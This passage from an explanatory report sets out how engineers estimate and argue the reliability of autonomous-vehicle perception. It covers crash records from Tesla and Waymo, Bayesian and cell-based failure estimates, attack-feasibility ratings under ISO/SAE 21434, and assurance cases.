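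Tesla began replacing its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone in 2021, Just Auto reports. With that change, it introduced software to detect when visibility was too poor for the cameras to work properly. According to NHTSA, this software may fail to detect such conditions or to warn the driver. In several crashes, Tesla's Full Self-Driving system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

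The original investigation examined how FSD detects and responds to poor visibility. According to NHTSA (2026), the upgraded one focuses on whether the system detects its own degradation and alerts the driver in time. Testing a detector on foggy images doesn't measure this. At 60 mph, a car covers 100 metres in 3.7 seconds. If fog limits visibility to that distance and the driver needs three seconds to react, as Pai assumed for pilots, less than a second remains for braking. The system therefore has to warn the driver when visibility falls, before there is an obstacle to detect.

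Tesla had built a safeguard for glare and fog, which are ordinary conditions, so the crashes suggest that it did not test the safeguard well enough before release. A later update did not clearly solve the problem, since by Tesla's own analysis it might have made a difference in only three of the nine crashes.

Calculating a failure rate from these nine crashes would require knowing how many miles drivers covered with FSD in glare or fog. The crash count may also be too low, since Electrek reports that NHTSA suspects under-reporting. NHTSA was looking into six further crashes and asked Tesla for more data in a letter dated 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

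### Deliberate attacks in field records

People interfere with driverless cars outside research. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. Crash records are a poor guide to attacks because they leave out incidents like these, in which a car stops without hitting anything.

A subtler attack would be even harder to find. Investigators could mistake a sticker on a sign for ordinary vandalism, and a projected pattern disappears when the attacker switches off the projector. The camera images that might reveal such an attack usually belong to the manufacturer. Outsiders often see only a shortened account, as Hill and Parkinson found with redacted federal records in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026).

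An absence of reported attacks would therefore be weak evidence that none had happened. If only one attack in a hundred were reported, an empty record would be compatible with about 300 attacks by the zero-failure rule. It would also be a poor basis for predicting next year's attacks, because someone can publish a method that works on a popular car and others can copy it immediately.

### New software and new cities

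Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from many versions of its software and hardware. The company pools the miles because smaller samples would have less statistical power, and points out that recent miles make up most of the total. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the effect of the service so far, but a claim about the current version also requires assuming that it is at least as safe as the earlier ones. If Waymo drove five million miles a week and restarted the count with each release, it would have to leave the software unchanged for 55 weeks to collect 275 million miles.

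Injury crash rates also vary by city. In Waymo's data, the rate for its vehicles ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. The rate for human drivers varies more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's percentage improvement over human drivers therefore depends heavily on how dangerous the local traffic is. None of these figures predicts what would happen in a city with snowy winters.

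### Using earlier evidence

Engineers usually know something about a car before it reaches the road, from simulation, proofs or the record of an earlier version. Bayesian statistics lets them combine that knowledge with data from road driving. The usual Bayesian method requires a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify one in such detail. When failures are very rare, the unjustified details can determine the estimated failure rate.

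In the conservative Bayesian inference used by Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues, engineers state only their confidence, θ, that the death rate per mile is at or below some ambitious goal, ε. The method then uses whichever prior distribution consistent with that statement gives the least confidence in the claim being tested.

Suppose the claim is that the death rate is at most p. If no deaths occur, the worst prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest on a rate barely above p, because a car that is only just too dangerous is the hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After n miles without a death, the odds that the claim is true are approximately

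θ / (1 − θ) × exp((p − ε) · n).

Zhao and colleagues set p at the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and ε at a hundredth of that. For 95% confidence, the odds have to reach 19 to 1:

| Confidence in the goal before road testing | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

The middle row follows from the formula and is not in the paper. Strong earlier evidence cuts the requirement to a quarter of RAND's 275 million miles, while weak evidence raises it.

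The reduction in miles depends on a strong initial belief. Engineers in the last row start out 90% sure that the car has about one death in nine billion miles, and the 69 million miles only raise their confidence in the much weaker claim to 95%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the initial confidence could come from a simple, separately verified safety system that stops the car if the learned components fail, but they acknowledge that how to support such strong beliefs still needs investigation. A safety system can only stop the car if it detects that something is wrong, and Tesla's experience suggests that it may not do so in poor visibility.

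The method also requires many more miles than an ordinary Bayesian calculation once people have died. After 43 deaths, it requires 79 billion miles to support a rate 20% below the human one, even with 90% initial confidence, whereas an ordinary Bayesian calculation that starts with all rates equally likely requires 6.4 billion.

An extension of the method deals with new versions and new cities. Engineers state how confident they are, φ, that the death rate after the change is no higher than before. If they have already driven 69 million miles without a death and started with 90% confidence in the goal, the further miles needed to make the same claim are:

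| Confidence that the change did no harm | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

A doubt of one in a hundred about an update therefore adds 19 million miles to the distance required. With a doubt of one in five, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, because the old version had direct evidence that it met the goal, while the new one has only a comparison with its predecessor.

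Simulation and repeated tests of known problems can raise confidence in an update, but they help less with a move from Phoenix to a snowy city, where the conditions are new. In this example, if engineers were no more than 10% confident that the move did no harm, the method would give no support to the claim, however many miles the cars then drove without a death. The engineers would need separate evidence about driving in snow.

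## Combining the evidence into a reliability claim

If a car will drive in both Phoenix and a snowy city, engineers need evidence from each, which they must then combine into one failure rate. They usually take a weighted average, multiplying the model's estimated failure rate in each condition by how often that condition occurs and adding the results. This works for weather, dirt and sensor noise, but not for attackers, who can choose the conditions.

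### Three kinds of weather

Suppose a sign detector works in three conditions. (The numbers are invented.)

| Condition | Share of signs | Failure probability per sign | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 90% | 10⁻⁶ | 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Rain | 9% | 10⁻⁴ | 9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Low sun | 1% | 10⁻² | 100 × 10⁻⁶ |
| All | 100% | | about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

Low sun causes 91% of the failures. Making the detector perfect in clear weather would reduce the total by less than 1%. If engineers exclude low sun from the operating envelope, the failure probability for the remaining signs is

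(0.9 × 10⁻⁶ + 9 × 10⁻⁶) / 0.99 = 10⁻⁵,

which is eleven times lower. The car then has to recognise low sun and do something else, such as slow down. If its runtime monitor misses one low-sun encounter in ten, the failure probability is 2 × 10⁻⁵, and it is higher still if the monitor tends to miss the encounters in which the detector fails.

The share of use that falls under each condition is also an estimate, and the overall reliability figure depends on it. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026), the language model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. Its overall accuracy would be 87% if nine tasks in ten resembled the first test and the rest resembled the second, but 59% if those proportions were reversed. The paper applies the same reasoning to autonomous vehicles, for which engineers need the probability of each possible scenario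 as well as a list of them.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) proposes estimating the share of signs seen in each condition from a usage log and including the uncertainty of those estimates in the final claim. If 10 of 1,000 independently logged signs appeared in low sun, the true share could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%. The detector's overall failure probability would then be between about 6 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, even if the failure probability in each condition were known exactly.

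In practice those probabilities are also uncertain, and the uncertainty matters most in common conditions. After 3,000 clear-weather trials without a failure, the zero-failure rule gives a bound of 10⁻³. Clear weather could then contribute up to 9 × 10⁻⁴, eight times the total in the table. Testers may therefore need to run most of their trials in clear weather, although most failures happen in low sun. Adding three 95% bounds also lowers the guaranteed confidence to 85%, because each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong.

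### Dividing the inputs into cells

Weather categories are coarse, and the failure probability can vary widely within each. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, proposed dividing the inputs into very small cells instead. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extended the method to images and vehicles. The formula is the same weighted sum:

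λ = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ

Here λ is the probability that the model misclassifies the next input, Opᵢ is the probability that this input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the model gets wrong. There are four steps:

1. Choose a cell size small enough that all inputs in a cell have the same correct label. The researchers base it on the smallest distance between recorded inputs with different labels.
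2. Estimate how often each cell occurs. They place a small bell-shaped curve on every recorded input and add the curves together, so that cells near many recorded inputs get a high probability.
3. Estimate the failing share in each cell by random sampling or multilevel splitting. If a verifier proves part of a cell safe, only the rest can contain failures.
4. Multiply, add, and combine the uncertainties into a confidence bound.

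Dong and colleagues first tried this on points in a square, which could represent red and green traffic lights described by two measurements. They used 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells, which take about 42 minutes to process at 0.04 seconds each. The estimated failure probability was 0.489%, with an upper bound of 0.490% at 97.5% confidence. An unweighted average over all cells was lower, at 0.298%, because the most common inputs lay near the boundary between the two classes, where the model made most of its errors.

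However, the model's error on ordinary test data was 1.8%, nearly four times the upper bound. On a second set of points, the method gave 0.83% and the ordinary test 8.0%. The researchers take such gaps as a sign that the models are robust. But if the test data follow the operational profile, both methods estimate the same quantity and should roughly agree.

One likely cause is how the method labels cells with no recorded input. It takes the model's most frequent answer in such a cell as the correct label, so a cell that the model gets entirely wrong is counted as having no errors. The gap was largest for the sparse dataset, which leaves many cells empty, and smallest for the dense one (0.52% against 0.79%). Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this voting rule is a strong assumption in regions where a model performs very poorly, and suggest that people could label inputs from those regions.

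The method also depends on several other assumptions:

- The recorded data follow the operational profile. Training data often don't, because developers collect similar numbers of examples for each class.
- The cells are small enough for every input in a cell to have the same correct label.
- Inputs are spread evenly within each cell. Real changes in lighting may not be.
- The estimates for different cells are independent of one another.

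### An underwater vehicle and a ground vehicle

A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 brightness values. Even if testers split each value into only two ranges, the number of cells would have about 59,000 digits. Dong and colleagues therefore use a neural network to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers and estimate frequencies in this compressed form. They then measure the share of inputs that fail in small regions around a limited number of real images. This adds the assumption that nearly all the uncertainty comes from the choice of images.

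| Images and training | Error on ordinary test images | Estimated failure probability | Regions | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, standard training | 2.4% | 0.047% | 70,000 | 8 hours |
| Digits, attack training | 2.1% | 0.018% | 70,000 | 8 hours |
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 8.5% | 31.5% | 25,000 | 47 hours |
| CIFAR-10, attack training | 16.3% | 9.7% | 25,000 | 47 hours |

The times are calculated from the reported seconds per region. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, adversarial training nearly doubled the ordinary test error but cut the estimated failure probability by more than two thirds. Which model is better in use depends on whether pixel brightness in real images varies as much as in the test, which allowed changes of up to 0.1 per pixel.

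The estimates for digits are 50 to 120 times lower than the ordinary test errors. Dong and colleagues attribute this to a very uneven operational profile, but the method also appears to count frequency twice. It picks images at random from the recorded data, where common kinds already appear more often, and then weights those kinds more heavily. In the weather example, the same double counting would give a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, because low sun would have almost no weight in the average.

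The first vehicle in the case studies is a simulated underwater robot that inspects equipment such as pipes and gas tanks. Its detector, YOLOv3, has to recognise six kinds of object. The researchers listed what could go wrong in each part of the system and used a fault tree to trace how a misclassification could bring the robot too close to the equipment. They suggest using human divers' performance as a safety target, but note that there may be too little data on it.

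The second is a real wheeled robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign. For both vehicles, the researchers compared standard training with attack training. Average precision is a score from 0 to 1 that falls with missed and false detections:

| Detector | Standard training | Attack training |
|---|---|---|
| Underwater robot, all objects | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Ground robot, all signs | 0.99 | 0.80 |
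| Ground robot, stop sign | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Ground robot, one-way sign | 0.99 | 0.52 |

Dong and colleagues present the vehicles' failure probabilities only as graphs. Attack training lowered the estimated failure probability for the underwater robot. They warn that it may have made the ground robot's detector less reliable, because the detector lost so much accuracy on ordinary images. The case studies show that engineers can carry out the whole procedure on a vehicle, but not that either robot is safe enough, because there is no numerical target.

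The best evidence that the method gives correct results comes from a medical tool with only 11 inputs, where the method's results agreed with those from 100,000 ordinary random samples. With so few inputs, though, ordinary sampling is a practical alternative unless failures are very rare.

### Why attackers defeat the average

For deliberate attacks, the expected harm has three factors:

harmful attacks per year = attempts per year × P(success, if attempted) × P(harm, if successful)

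Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fleet faces 20 attempted attacks a year, half of them succeed, and one success in a hundred causes a crash. The expected number of crashes is then 0.1 a year. Vehicle tests can estimate the success rate of a particular attack, and closed-loop simulation can help estimate how often a success causes a crash, but neither provides an estimate of how many attacks will be attempted.

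The weighted average can't replace the second factor, because it weights conditions by how often they occur naturally, and an attacker can choose when to attack. An attacker who waits for low sun faces a detector that fails 1% of the time, about 90 times as often as average.

Dividing the conditions more finely makes the difference between the average and worst-condition failure probabilities larger. Suppose all the failures in low sun happen at one sun angle, which accounts for 1% of low-sun driving, and the detector always fails at that angle. If engineers treat that angle as a separate condition, the average stays at 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, but the failure probability in the worst condition rises from 1% to 100%. If each condition is a single input, the attacker's chance of success depends only on whether a failing input exists and whether the attacker can find and produce it, which is the question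 of worst-case robustness.

Even a complete record of past attacks is a poor guide to the number of future attempts. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, note that the first attack on a type of electronic component can take weeks or months of preparation, while later attackers need only the published procedure and the same equipment. If publication raised the attempts in the example from 20 to 2,000 a year and the success rate from 50% to 90%, the expected number of crashes would rise from 0.1 a year, or about one in ten years of records, to 18 a year.

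### How ISO/SAE 21434 rates attacks

UN Regulation No. 155 requires carmakers to assess cybersecurity risks before a vehicle can be approved. ISO/SAE 21434 sets out how to do this without estimating how often attacks will happen. Engineers identify what an attacker could target, describe the possible damage and work out the paths an attack could take. They rate the impact from negligible to severe and the feasibility from very low to high. They then combine the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5, and the manufacturer decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

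The standard leaves the method for rating feasibility open but includes three examples. The most detailed one adds up points for the effort required:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | layperson 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
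| Opportunity | unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0, specialised 4, custom-made 7, several custom-made kinds 9 |

A total of up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

The risk value of an attack can rise without any change to the car. For example, a car might mistake a printed poster for a speed-limit sign. Developing the poster requires up to six months, an expert, public information, easy access to the roadside and an ordinary printer. These score 17 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 24 points, so the feasibility is low. Once the expert puts the image online, a layperson can print it in a day, so the total falls to 1 and the feasibility becomes high. If the impact is severe, the risk value rises from 3 to 5. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) gives severe impact and high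 feasibility as the highest-risk combination.

The other two examples in the standard are cruder. Breier and Hou studied attacks on vehicle electronics and found that both examples always give the lowest feasibility rating to attacks requiring physical access to a component. Attacks on an open debugging port and on a key inside a well-protected chip therefore get the same rating. The points method can rate these differently, but it gave one electromagnetic attack all four possible ratings, depending on the attacker and how much was already known. An attack using a roadside poster requires no access to the car, so its category is not obvious.

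In *SoK*, a 2024 review of attacks on vehicle cameras, Kühr, Hamad and colleagues applied criteria from the standard to published research. They rated five of 14 physical-world attacks as high risk, and all five used projectors, lasers or other light sources. Most attacks with stickers, printed images or specially made objects received a low rating, often because the attacker had to know the model's internals. Some of those ratings may be out of date, since the newer false signs that Ma and colleagues tested fooled production cars whose software the researchers had never seen.

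Measuring an attacker's effort directly does not produce a single number either. Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, measured an attack that poisoned a road-sign classifier's training data. It took 21 steps, 1,037 seconds and about 8 gigabytes of graphics memory. They found no sound way to combine these figures and recommend interpreting them separately.

A feasibility rating ranks attacks by priority, but a rating of "low" doesn't correspond to any probability. Engineers therefore can't add it to the 10⁻⁵ from the weather example and have to state the risk from attacks separately.

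### Should attack tests count towards safety?

Zhao assigns worst-case robustness to security and probabilistic robustness to safety. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly separates security, which requires engineers to analyse a malicious attacker, from reliability and safety, which they can study in operation without attackers. This distinction fits how failure probabilities are calculated, because the calculation requires knowing how often each condition occurs, and such frequencies exist for weather but not for attacks.

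Others see attack tests as useful for safety even if nobody ever attacks the system. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* lists estimating the worst case in real-world settings as a separate reason for such tests, citing a self-driving car's vision system as an example. Meyers and colleagues argue that dust or a faulty sensor could produce a harmful perturbation by accident. The argument has some force because engineers don't know the frequencies of many rare faults either. Nobody has counted how often glare, a dirty lens and a damaged sign coincide, but engineers don't need that count if the model withstands every perturbation within a limit.

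*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) points out that an attack test is informative only to the extent that the attack would find a failure if one existed. Attack tests also miss failures caused by changes beyond the perturbation limit, such as snow on a sign. They therefore can't supply the failure rate that a safety target requires, though they are a good way to find weaknesses and choose between models.

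A third group doubts that anyone can demonstrate very low failure rates. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in 1993 that testing could not confirm the extreme reliability that some industries wanted from software. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) warns that test evidence alone may not be enough to support the numerical targets for learned components, which could keep some innovative systems off the market. It describes an alternative in which developers show that they have reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable. This can justify their effort, but it doesn't give a regulator an estimate of how often the system will fail.

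The doubt is well founded for a camera model that must meet a target of 10⁻⁹ by itself, because three billion independent trials are impractical. It is much less convincing at 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, where 30,000 or 300,000 trials without a failure would be enough. Designers who need a lower rate have to get it from redundancy, and then need evidence that the redundant parts don't fail together.

### Recording the claim in an assurance case

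An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and links each of those to evidence. Operators of British nuclear plants must produce one. ANSI/UL 4600 gives guidance on such arguments for autonomous vehicles, and ISO/PAS 8800 gives guidance on them for automotive AI.

Dong and colleagues start from the claim that the system is acceptably safe and work down through a fault tree to the object detector. They divide its task into classifying an object, locating it, detecting it in time and tracking it, but work out the argument only for classification. They define the failure probability for the first image in which an object is large enough to count as visible, which avoids treating successive images of the same object as independent trials. They turn every assumption of the cell method into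 a claim that needs its own support.

For the sign detector in the weather example, part of the case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside low sun, the detector misses at most one sign in 100,000 | Tests in clear weather and rain, weighted by frequency | Failures concentrated in a condition that nobody tested separately |
| Rain affects 9% of signs | A year of fleet records | A move to a wetter city |
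| The car recognises low sun | Graded tests of the monitor | Glare that disables the monitor and the detector together |
| Known attacks have low feasibility | Expert ratings and vehicle tests | A newly published attack |

Assurance 2.0, an approach developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, uses the term "defeaters" for the doubts in the last column. Engineers have to record each one and either answer it or assess the remaining risk.

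The evidence can be less detailed than the claim requires. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. Suppose its log shows that four of 50,000 decisions were wrong, but not whether they were needless interventions or missed dangers. The 95% upper bound on the probability of a missed danger is 6 × 10⁻⁵ if all four were needless interventions, and three times as high, 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, if all four were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that claims based on such incomplete records can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to be conservative.

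Classifying the errors can be hard too. If the car brakes and doesn't crash, nobody can observe whether it would have crashed without braking. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened from the data recorded before the car braked, usually by simulation, and the result then depends on the simulator.

### What to re-test after an update

Retraining can change a model's answer to any input, including inputs it used to get right. Suppose engineers retrain the sign detector to cope with low sun and reduce its failure probability there from 10⁻² to 10⁻³. If the failure probability in clear weather meanwhile rises from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, the total is

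0.9 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.09 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁴,

about the same as before the update. Engineers who re-tested only in low sun would report a tenfold improvement.

How much they have to repeat depends on what has changed:

| Change | Needs new evidence | Usually still valid |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | Failure probabilities in every condition, proofs, attack tests, monitor tests, closed-loop tests | Frequencies of conditions, correct labels, test scenarios |
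| New camera | All of the above, plus the sensor's noise and faults | Frequencies of weather and traffic |
| New city | Frequencies of conditions, tests in unfamiliar conditions | Failure probabilities in conditions that are truly the same |
| Newly published attack | Attack tests and feasibility ratings | Estimates for natural perturbations |

The last two rows apply even if the software stays the same. Dong and colleagues therefore suggest updating the operational profile from data collected in use, watching for sudden changes, and dividing the inputs into new cells if examples with different labels are closer together than expected. Records also have to include the software version, or engineers can't tell which model produced a failure.

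Engineers can use conservative Bayesian inference to carry over some evidence from the old version, but only as far as they can justify their confidence that the update did no harm. Salako and Muhammad cite a related method by Peter Bishop and colleagues for releasing vehicles in stages. The manufacturer starts with limited operation, calculates a conservative probability of completing the next stage without a failure, and expands operation as the vehicles accumulate more safe use.
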